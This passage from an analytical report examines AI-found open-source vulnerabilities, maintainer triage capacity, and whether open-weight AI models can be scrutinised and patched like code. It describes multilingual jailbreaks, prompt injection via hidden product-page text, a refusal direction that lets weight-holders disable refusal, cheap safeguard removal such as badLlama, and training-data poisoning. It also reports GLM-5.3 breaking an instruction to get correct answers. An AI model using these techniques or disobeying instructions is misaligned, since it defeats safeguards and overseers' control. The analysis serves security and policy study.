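| Flaws fixed by 15 November | 55 | 55.6% | The projects' maintainers |
| Fixes in a published release | 14 | 25.5% | The projects' maintainers |

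About one candidate in 99 reached a maintainer, one in 178 led to a fix, and one in 699 had led to a fix in a published release. These ratios combine the number of candidates from Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, with counts for the later stages from 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a fix. At that rate, the six projects would have needed about 4,900 to 9,800 hours to read all 9,791 candidates, or roughly two to five years of full-time work for one person. Reading only the 99 reports that the researchers passed on would take 50 to 99 hours. The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. If all seven worked on every project, that comes to 84 working days, or nearly seven hours per report. Although that is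 a lot of time per report, the total is far less than the maintainers would have spent reading every candidate.

Microsoft paid for the scanning, and Microsoft and GitHub paid the people who filtered the results. Both companies have an interest in a good result, since Microsoft was testing the scanner with customers and announced a new version of its security model alongside the findings. The six projects had also received money from GitHub's open-source security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. The published figures don't show how many real flaws the filter discarded. Seven people could not have examined 9,791 candidates closely in 84 working days, so software must have rejected most of them.

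Curl's maintainers did this checking themselves for another scanner. In late October the project joined OSS-Scanner, a free service that Anthropic modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported that the maintainers judged five of them to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no bug at all. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the flaw it described. Most of the 41 real problems were ones that no user had ever run into, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

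### Who gets the fixes first

Companies and governments responded to the surge in AI-found bugs with funding and coalitions. Some of these efforts send help to maintainers, and others deliver fixes to paying customers.

| Effort (2026) | Backers | Who gets help first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants (March) | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Maintainers, mainly as help with triage | As programmes reach each project |
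| Lightwell (May) | IBM and Red Hat | Paying customers | Once Red Hat has built a corrected package, after coordinating with the upstream project |
| Athena (June) | Chainguard, with banks and technology companies | Members | Before public disclosure |
| Akrites (June) | Linux Foundation, with AI and cloud companies | Maintainers, through a shared response team | Before public disclosure |
| Gold Eagle (July) | US government | Open-source projects and critical infrastructure companies | Order unclear |
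| Open Secure AI Alliance (July) | Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear |

The grants total $12.5 million and go to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL once charged, that would buy 50,000 hours, enough for one person to work for about a year on each of the 28 projects in Stenberg's poll, including curl. GitHub added $5.5 million in computing credits and funding. Kroah-Hartman, whose kernel team is among those affected, said that grants alone would not solve the problem and that overworked maintainers needed active help with triage.

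IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion investment in Lightwell, 400 times the grants, along with 20,000 of their own engineers. These are the companies' own figures, and not all the money will go toward repairing open-source code. Lightwell presumably attracts more money than a grant because it sells something that non-customers don't get, such as a tested fix for the exact version a bank is running. Red Hat told Infosecurity Magazine that when a customer brings a vulnerability report, its staff triage it, write the patch, and coordinate with the upstream project to make sure the fix is acceptable there. IBM offers a more basic service free to over 185 universities and 100 non-profit organizations.

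Members of the Athena coalition get a longer head start, because they can install patched software before anyone discloses the flaws. They pool the flaws they have found using restricted AI models, and Chainguard, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, patches them privately. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the projects. Two large banks had asked Chainguard for help because they were finding more flaws than they could fix.

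This gives Athena's members a reason to pay, but it leaves everyone else running the vulnerable version for longer. It also relies on dozens of companies keeping the fixes secret. Attackers can study a patched program to work out what changed, and somebody probably did this with a preliminary fix for Log4j in 2021. Even after a private patch, a maintainer must still decide whether it suits every other user. By early July, Chainguard's chief executive said that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high in severity. If 1% of the 40,000 reached maintainers as separate reports, that would be 400, as many as OpenSSL received in a year.

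Akrites is closer to what the maintainers have asked for. The Linux Foundation announced it as a shared team for handling security incidents, with a standard confidential process for reporting flaws to projects. It is meant to collect findings from other efforts, including Red Hat's and Chainguard's. If it works, a maintainer would hear about a flaw once instead of from every company that found it. Gold Eagle is also meant to be a clearinghouse, run by the government with private partners. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing federal resources, which suggests little new money. The financial industry's Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, formed in June, has similar aims to the other coalitions.

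Curl also treats paying customers better, but its customers pay the people who maintain the code. Those customers kept their service in July, and the project planned to warn them and the Linux distributions about the high-severity flaw before the October release.

### AI that writes the fixes

If a model can find a flaw, it may also be able to repair it, which would ease the shortage. Syme's *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* provides some evidence for this from 13 open-source projects that used an AI agent. The agent and the maintainers closed 578 issues, and the typical project closed issues eight times as fast as before and accepted changes ten times as fast. Many of the projects had been largely dormant, which makes large multiples easier to reach, and the study came from GitHub, which sells AI coding tools. The agent reduced the work of writing changes, but the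 maintainers still had to approve them, and Syme found that the most important factor was how quickly they decided to act.

AI-written patches that look finished often need more work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bugs, and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also checked patches for 27 issues to see whether the tests had rejected valid work, and found only one such case. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published this in March, and later models may do better. But in November curl's maintainers still had to do most of the repair work for OSS-Scanner's findings themselves, even though many came with a suggested patch and a few of those patches had been used almost unchanged.

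AI has reduced the work of triage in one way. Writing a small program that triggers a flaw used to take a reporter considerable skill, and now takes a prompt or two. A maintainer can run the program instead of arguing about whether the flaw exists. But reports have become very long, so reading them takes up some of the time saved.

In 2025 Stenberg was among the best-known critics of AI-written reports. But when some people urged him to ignore anything that involved AI in autumn 2026, he answered that this would betray curl's users, because the reports were mostly accurate. He now also uses AI to review proposed changes. The AI reviewers often find another issue or two after the human reviewers can find nothing more, though he thinks human review is still much better overall. People and models seem to miss different problems, which is the kind of diversity Raymond later said he had meant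 by "many eyes".

### Raymond's law when finding is cheap

When Raymond first worked out his law, Torvalds told him that finding a bug was harder than fixing it. But a Netty maintainer in the Microsoft pilot said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

Suppose a project has H hours a month for security work. Triage takes h hours per report, a share c of the reports are real, and each real flaw takes r hours to fix. An average report then costs h + cr hours. Once reports arrive faster than the project can handle them, the number of flaws it fixes each month is

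cH / (h + cr).

The number of reports no longer appears. With 100 hours a month and one hour of triage per report, the results are as follows.

| | Share of reports that are real | Hours per fix | Reports handled | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered reports | 10% | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Unfiltered, with a useful draft fix | 10% | 5 | 67 | 7 |
| Filtered | 50% | 10 | 17 | 8 |
| Filtered, with a useful draft fix | 50% | 5 | 29 | 14 |

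If the project already receives 50 unfiltered reports a month, sending it 500 produces no extra fixes. Filtering the reports and drafting good patches nearly triples the number of fixes. This is the best argument for the Microsoft pilot's design, and it shows that a company scanning thousands of projects does little good unless it also pays for the later steps. The model assumes that all flaws are equally serious and that H is constant. In practice, H will shrink as a team tires, which is why a month off may have harmed curl's users less than it seems.

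The many-eyes claim is now more accurate about finding flaws than ever. Models supply much of the expertise that people with modest skills lack, so those people can search code that nobody had examined closely. But this meets only the first two of the four conditions for openness to make software safer, that somebody looks and that they can recognize a flaw. Maintainers' time has become the limit, so the number of people searching is a worse guide to security than it was when few people searched.

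Attackers can use the same tools. The duplicate reports on the kernel's list are strong evidence that people working separately now find the same flaws, contrary to what Rescorla expected in 2004. If five researchers have reported a flaw, an attacker could probably find it too, so keeping the report private protects users less than it used to. This supports curl's and the kernel's decisions to handle such flaws publicly. It also makes a long queue of unfixed reports more dangerous.

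Users then have to install what the maintainers release. In 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a guest post by the head of a company that co-sponsored the survey, reported that the most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Among the 30% of teams with a dedicated person or group for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. That may be because better-funded teams are more likely to have both the role and the time. Whatever the reason, most organizations that receive curl's 81 fixes will have nobody in that role.

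## Where the comparison with open-weight models holds and where it breaks

Curl's users at least have fixes to install. An open-weight AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so it is harder to say what a fix would be. Supporters of publishing such models still rely heavily on open-source software's record and make much the same claim about models that others made about code.

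### The argument by analogy

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in July 2024, when the company released a new version of Llama, its family of open-weight models. He compared Llama with Linux, which had overtaken many closed versions of Unix, and argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because so many people can scrutinize them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that this is a stronger claim than saying the benefits of openness outweigh its added risks. He made a different argument about deliberate misuse, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, that if AI is widely used, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors".

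The argument from scrutiny is strong. A company with a closed model decides who may test it and how much of the results become public. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, including with methods that need access to the weights. Testers in many countries will try more languages and more uses than one company's staff. Other people can repeat their tests on the same model, whereas a company can change a closed model without telling its customers. In the detection formula, openness should raise k, the number of people who look, and possibly p, because testers can see inside the model.

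Meta later became more cautious. Writing about superintelligence in July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). He seems to have accepted that scrutiny might not be enough for some future models.

A year later Meta nevertheless signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Fortune (2026) described the coalition behind it as led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The letter states that open-source software has shown "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The programmer Simon Willison read it as an attempt to head off US limits on open weights (Willison (2026),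 in *Open letters about AI development*). Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips, computing power or services that run open-weight models. The letter claims only that transparency "can be" more secure, which fits Schryen's finding of no significant difference between open and closed packages but gives little reason to expect open models to be safer.

Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, predicted that open models would become part of the most secure foundation for computing, as he thinks Linux did. He cited an incident in which proprietary models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and defenders used open-weight models to respond. That incident shows that defenders benefit from having capable models of their own, but not that public scrutiny makes a model safer. Nvidia's Justin Boitano came closer to the many-eyes claim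 in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, where he said that open development lets independent researchers find blind spots. In the same article, an analyst at the research firm IDC worried that open source consists of "a bunch of people that are doing things for free" and asked how anyone could validate their work.

The most detailed case for openness came from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 experts held by Mozilla and Columbia University in November 2024. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), concluded that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, repairs by many separate groups, and oversight from different cultures. They also treated safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. These were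 the agreed views of a group that included staff from Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral, and no experiment tested them. The group acknowledged gaps, including a shortage of multilingual tests.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, rejected the analogy. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he said that open source works well for operating systems but that people can't scrutinize AI models in the same way. Whether he is right depends on the step of security work.

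### The same steps on code and on weights

The table shows what an outsider can do at each step of security work on open-source code and on model weights published without their training data.

| Step | Open-source code | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Yes, by reading or testing | Yes, by prompting the model or examining its weights |
| Locate the cause | Usually, down to the line | In part, but the cause may lie in unpublished data |
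| Write a fix | Yes, often in a few lines | In part, by fine-tuning or adding a filter |
| Have it accepted | Yes, if a maintainer agrees | No established route |
| Distribute it | Through package managers and automatic updates | No established channel, and old copies still work |

The software vulnerability Heartbleed came from a single missing length check in OpenSSL. A model's weakness might be that it refuses a dangerous request in English but answers the same request in a language that was rare in its training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review by security researchers at ETH Zurich, reports that several research teams have found this weakness in real models.

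Finding the model's flaw may take less skill than finding Heartbleed. Anyone who speaks the language can do it with a handful of prompts, and because they have the weights, no company can close their account for trying. However, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to repeat the prompt and report how often the model fails.

Locating the cause is harder. A programmer could point to the place in OpenSSL's code where the comparison should have been. Zingg and colleagues think the model probably learned the language well enough to answer but not well enough to recognize that the request is harmful. Researchers with the weights have found some support for this. Models seem to refuse through largely the same internal mechanism in every language, but they separate harmful from harmless prompts less reliably outside English. However, nobody outside the company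 can check how many safety examples in that language the training data contained. Nobel and colleagues give the milder example of some models overusing the word "delve", perhaps because their training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, though outsiders can only guess.

A reviewer can read OpenSSL's fix and see that it handles all 65,536 values the length field can hold. An outsider could fine-tune the model on refusals in the neglected language, and there is evidence that safety training in many languages reduces the problem. But reading the new weights won't show whether the repair is complete, so the outsider has to test it. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen harmful prompts produce no harmful answer. A model that still failed on one in 1,000 such prompts would pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. So the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate of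 0.1%, at which a million such requests would get about 1,000 harmful answers. An attacker who searched for wording that works would succeed more often.

Zingg and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning and "unlearning", which is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, sometimes only make a flaw harder to detect. They conclude that only retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove a vulnerability, and that even a retrained model may produce unsafe answers.

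Stephen Henson could read the Heartbleed patch before he added it to OpenSSL. Fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every number in a model, so a developer who received altered weights from a stranger couldn't read them to see what else they did. The weights would be as opaque as the binary test files Jia Tan added to xz. A careful developer would instead ask for the stranger's examples, check them and use them in its own training. Outsiders can therefore contribute evidence and data to a model much more easily than a finished repair.

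The developer can publish a corrected model, but has no established way to push it to people who already have the old one. Some run the model offline and may never hear about the correction. Others have fine-tuned their own copies, and the new weights would replace those copies instead of repairing them. The difference from software is partly a matter of degree, since many printers and firewalls stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed after a fix was released.

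### Pull requests and forks

Nobel and colleagues argue that open-source development depends on two practices, pull requests and forks, that have no equivalent for a model without public training data. In a pull request, an outsider proposes a change to the original project. Intel and AMD add support for their chips to Linux this way, and every other user benefits. In a fork, someone copies the project and develops it separately, as Apple did when it built Darwin, the core of macOS, from existing open-source code.

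Nobel and colleagues argue that an outsider can't confidently propose an improvement to a model without being able to predict its effect, which would require experimenting with the training data. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3. They compare a trained model to a cake, from which nobody can work out all the ingredients or exactly how the baker made it. They also note that Llama 3.2's licence restricts very large companies and certain uses, which breaks the usual definition of open source. Meta could remove those restrictions with small changes to the licence, but outsiders would still lack the training data.

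The objection about pull requests is convincing, although having the training data would solve only part of the problem. Even with all the data, a developer couldn't review a set of altered weights line by line. But outsiders could propose changes to the data or the training code, which the developer could use the next time it trained a model.

The objection about forks is too strong, because teams have taken open-weight models in new directions without the original training data. Zingg and colleagues list several models whose makers continued training someone else's published weights, including Bulgaria's BgGPT, which started from Google's Gemma 2. Singapore's SEA-LION project published the data for its first model, but for its third it continued training Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. These teams adapted the models to languages the original developers had served less well.

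Their models may have inherited flaws from the originals, though, and they still depend on Google or Meta for a better starting point. Nobel and colleagues are right that outsiders must redo their changes whenever the underlying model advances, which is a serious burden for volunteers. OpenSSL's length check had to be written only once because later versions kept it, but a volunteer who repairs one release of Llama has to test the next and possibly repair it again.

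### Who a patch protects

In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (2024), Cable and Black, two officials responsible for open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divided the harms from open models into two classes. The first is harms that the deployer, the person or organization running the model, may seek deliberately, such as cyberattacks and fake intimate images of real people. The second is harms that the deployer wants to avoid, such as a security flaw in a model used by an operator of critical infrastructure.

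Software patches mostly prevent harms that the deployer wants to avoid. The owner of a server with Heartbleed could lose its own data and its customers' passwords, so it had a reason to install the fix. Zingg and colleagues point out that every user who installs such a patch leaves attackers with fewer targets. If 990,000 of a vulnerable program's million users update it, attackers have only 1% as many targets as before.

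Suppose a million people have downloaded a model that will explain how to make a weapon, and 990,000 of them replace it with a corrected version. The few who want the explanation will be among the other 10,000. Their victims don't have to be users of the model, so the danger to them is about the same as before. An attacker can also get the old version from anyone who kept a copy. The letter's signatories accept much of this. They wrote that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

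The division isn't exact for software either. Criminals use unpatched computers to attack other people, and the computers' owners may not notice or care. But few owners want this to happen, and a warning or an automatic update will reach many of them.

The model that answers dangerous requests in a rare language could cause both kinds of harm. A company that uses it in a customer-service chatbot doesn't want such answers, so it will welcome a better version or a filter. Someone who downloads it to get those answers will ignore both. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, mostly causes harm that the model's user doesn't want. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a seller who hides text on a product page to make shopping agents choose a more expensive product. The agent's owner pays for the mistake, so outside testing and regular updates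 could help much as they do with software.

Safeguards inside a published model are weak against deliberate misuse. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person can remove them for less than $200, and that someone has already distributed a version of Llama without safeguards, called badLlama. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, and Zingg and colleagues describe it as one of the few safeguards that remain robust after release. Cable and Black suggested such filtering for intimate images. But the developer has to filter the data before publishing the model, so volunteers who download the weights cannot help with it.

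Cable and Black made another argument for openness, which the Columbia Convening quoted with approval. People have long published cybersecurity tools that both attackers and defenders can use, and most security experts think the benefits to defenders outweigh the harms, partly because attackers would often get such tools anyway. This argument doesn't depend on anyone scrutinizing the model. It is plausible for finding software flaws, since the same model can help both an attacker and a maintainer of curl. It is much weaker for fake intimate images, because having the model doesn't protect the person pictured.

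### CISA's advice in 2026

In July 2026 CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, the guide says that before deploying a supposedly open-source AI model, an agency should ask whether it can see enough of how the developer built it, including the training data and process. If it can't, it should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage the risks more strictly, because it may be unable to tell whether someone has manipulated the model.

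CISA generally regards open-source software as no more or less risky than other software, with the advantage that agencies can assess the code themselves. It made an exception for AI because open-source AI licences "do not require the level of transparency needed", according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. Black, who had left the agency by then, praised the guide, especially its recommendations on using unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

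Treating a model as proprietary software is sensible when only its weights are published. Users can run, test and even alter the model without seeing what went into it, as they can with a program sold without its source code. They can also investigate such a program, and Andres Freund traced the xz backdoor partly with methods that work without source code. But weights may be harder to audit than ordinary proprietary software in one respect. A specialist can decode a compiled program's instructions one by one, while nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its weights in the same way.

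Still, weights give a customer more than a closed model behind an online service does. The customer can test the exact model it will use and knows that the vendor won't suddenly replace it. CISA's category is useful for deciding how far to trust a model's origins, but it doesn't cover everything outsiders can do with the weights.

### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of open models can answer many of these objections, and their best-supported answer is that open weights make research possible. Zingg and colleagues, who are sceptical of the analogy, write that much of what people know about language models' vulnerabilities came from research on open-weight models and also applied to closed ones. This research therefore benefits people who never download a model, but some of it also helps attackers. One study they cite found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls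 whether it refuses a request. The finding improved understanding of refusal, and it also gave anyone with the weights an easy way to switch refusal off.

Another answer is that outsiders' findings improve the next release, even if nobody can repair the current one. Retraining a model to correct one flaw would be very expensive, but a developer already training a new model can correct many reported flaws at little extra cost. This helps most with harms that deployers want to avoid, because those deployers have a reason to move to the new version.

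Fixing a deep flaw in an open-weight model can depend on its developer. Curl's users could repair their own copies if its maintainers refused to act, but someone who reports a deep flaw in Llama may have to wait for Meta, much like a customer of a proprietary vendor. There are also fewer established ways to share reports of flaws in models. Red Hat, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and others have proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange to collect and distribute findings about AI failures confidentially. It might serve some of the same purposes as shared vulnerability catalogues for code, but it would not distribute corrected weights.

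The comparison holds best for the software around a model. Wright argues that most of an AI agent's stack is ordinary software, including the harness (the program that runs the model and connects it to tools) and the sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. Zingg and colleagues agree that the usual arguments for open source apply to the code for training and running models. For example, some models on Hugging Face come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can find and flag like any other malicious code. Developers can also add guardrails to an open model and share them.

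Safety tools for open models have the same weaknesses as other open-source software, including the need for somebody to maintain them. François and colleagues found that these tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which wastes developers' time. Most closed models that companies offer online come with some filters built in. Many content filters are themselves models, so a mistake in one may not come from a line of code that a volunteer could correct. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can also leave the filter out, so filters protect mainly against harms that the deployer wants to prevent.

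Developers can also publish more than the weights. Fully open models come with their training data, or most of it, and the code that produced them. Examples include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and Switzerland's Apertus. With the data, an outsider could count the safety examples in the neglected language, search for the source of "delve", or check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Cable and Black recommended this kind of openness in 2024 because it lets others study a model and gain confidence that it contains no backdoors.

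Publishing the training data helps less with backdoors than people hoped. An attacker may need to plant only a few poisoned documents, and the data is far too large for anyone to read closely. Users also can't easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights. Reproducible builds let people make the equivalent check for software, but training a model twice on the same data usually gives different weights, and few organizations could afford to try it with a large model. Methods for verifying a training run have so far worked only for small models. Developers also often train fully open models partly on text from other models whose own data is secret.

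Publishing data has drawbacks too. An attacker can look through it for the languages with the fewest safety examples, and copyright holders can search it for their work. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led some developers to publish less.

In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, Sarah Myers West (2026) reasonably considers fully open models far better than closed ones, while accepting that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its code and data. She also thinks that publishing weights alone allows little more than "tinkering at the edges". Research on open weights suggests that she undervalues them, but her description fits the repairs outsiders can make. Developers publish only the weights of most models they call transparent, according to Zingg and colleagues, so outsiders who find a flaw in one will usually have to guess at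 the part of its cause that lies in the training data.

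## Who does safety work on open-weight models now

Outsiders can still test any model whose weights they have, and some publish their findings. For the best-known releases of 2026, most of these testers worked for government institutes or companies with a commercial interest in AI security.

### Four releases and their testers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Before that deadline, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could attack computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the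 attack. The agencies published the assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline, so Moonshot could still have changed its plans. The results are preliminary and cover only cyber capabilities.

Irregular, a security company that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, ran its own copy of Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also studies how well the model attacks, covering short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

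The broadest audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), has one named author, from the little-known Anzen Research. Agarwal tested the model's honesty, persuasiveness, dangerous knowledge, decisions about what to refuse, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). The tests ran on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and on another company's service, which used the official weights without a filter. Nobody outside the developer could make that comparison on a closed model. It is unclear who paid for the audit, if anyone did.

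Agarwal had good reason to test Kimi K3 on somebody else's computers, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At about four bits each, as in the version Agarwal tested, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. By contrast, a volunteer can read all of OpenSSL on a laptop. Renting access to a hosted model is cheap enough for a few thousand prompts, but fine-tuning a model of this size is beyond most individuals.

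Z.AI, a Beijing company, delayed its GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing and launched it in August, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none. Anthropic reported that the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and that fairly simple techniques got past its safeguards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with Z.AI and restricts access to its own strongest cyber model, but Irregular's results are consistent with Anthropic's.

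Irregular also told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) quotes Irregular's advice that organizations should test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, which leaves that testing to whoever installs the model.

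CAISI (2026) measured only the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released in April. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as US models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, which included two benchmarks that DeepSeek could not have trained on, put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. A US agency might be glad to find a Chinese model lagging, but CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Outside testers are supposed to correct developers' claims in this way.

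The fourth model is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In November, Gray Swan, an AI security company, included it in a public contest where participants attacked anonymous models.

| Model | Government institutes | Companies other than the developer | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | | Agarwal, as a comparison model |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Irregular | Agarwal |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST | Irregular, Anthropic | |
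| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | | Gray Swan | |

Governments ran three of these tests, companies ran four and one individual ran two. None came from a university or a non-profit. The list is certainly incomplete, because academics tend to publish later and test many models at once, and small audits are easy to miss. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and rule-breaking by agents running on Chinese models. But for these four models, no ordinary user seems to have found a serious flaw as Andres Freund did in xz.

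### What developers publish

Only the developer can test a model thoroughly before anyone else has it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what ten developers wrote about their own tests. These were the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a language model in 2025. For each one's most downloaded model, the review looked for five kinds of safeguard that users can't simply switch off.

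| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing what the model does after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Means of tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

Tampering here means changing a model, for instance by fine-tuning, to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. The count of six is also generous, because two of those developers wrote only one to three sentences, and some of the others described later safety training instead of filtering the original data.

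OpenAI was the only developer that reported testing a model after tampering with it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could get from it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level for biology. OpenAI then published the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel find the approach sensible but object that OpenAI applied its own standard without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

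Little had changed by spring 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices they checked for, and most met none. Casper co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent judgements of what developers ought to do, though it takes little judgement to see that a section is missing. Other researchers had similar complaints. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

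### Visitors to Hugging Face

If many people are examining open-weight models, they are probably doing so on Hugging Face, where most developers publish them. The site had about 160,000 repositories of generative models in January 2023 and 1.57 million in November 2024, according to François and colleagues. Each repository is a page from which people can download a model, read about it and propose changes.

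Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, analysed an earlier stage of this growth, when the site had 348,181 model repositories. Over 70% of the models had no downloads, and 1% of the models accounted for 99% of all downloads. They also drew a network linking developers who had worked together on a model, much as Meneely had done for files in the Linux kernel. A small core was very active, but 89% of the developers had no links. Activity in open-source code is also uneven, but outsiders usually send patches to popular projects on GitHub, and they can rarely do that for somebody else's weights.

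Many of the outsiders instead compress or adapt existing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) tracked 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. It found that the share held by Google, Meta and OpenAI had dropped sharply, while Chinese companies, community groups and unaffiliated developers had gained. It also describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress other people's models to run on cheaper hardware or adapt them for purposes such as making art. Some of these intermediaries are presumably volunteers, and others rely on their work, but it is closer to packaging software for a Linux distribution than to reviewing it for flaws.

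Download counts are even weaker evidence of review for models than for code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, but automated systems download the same model repeatedly, so the number of people downloading it is much smaller. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them test a model for harmful behaviour, and Hugging Face's public statistics couldn't show it.

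Documentation is easier to measure. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. Most included information about training, but the limitations and evaluation sections were each filled in on fewer than a fifth of the cards. Evaluation sections usually give accuracy scores, so the share of cards that report a safety test must be lower still. There seems to be no published figure for that share, and no 2026 figure for any of these shares.

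Some community effort goes into removing safeguards. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

Most visitors are users, and a minority are builders. Nobody has counted the reviewers among them, either because there are too few or because they draw too little attention to their work.

### Paying people to attack models

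Companies have found that they can get users to test their models for a while by offering prizes. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding undiscovered flaws in the smaller version. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and its prize fund was more than a quarter of the Core Infrastructure Initiative's annual funding for all its projects. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of test cases based on the contestants' findings. It is unclear how many of those findings led to a change in any later model.

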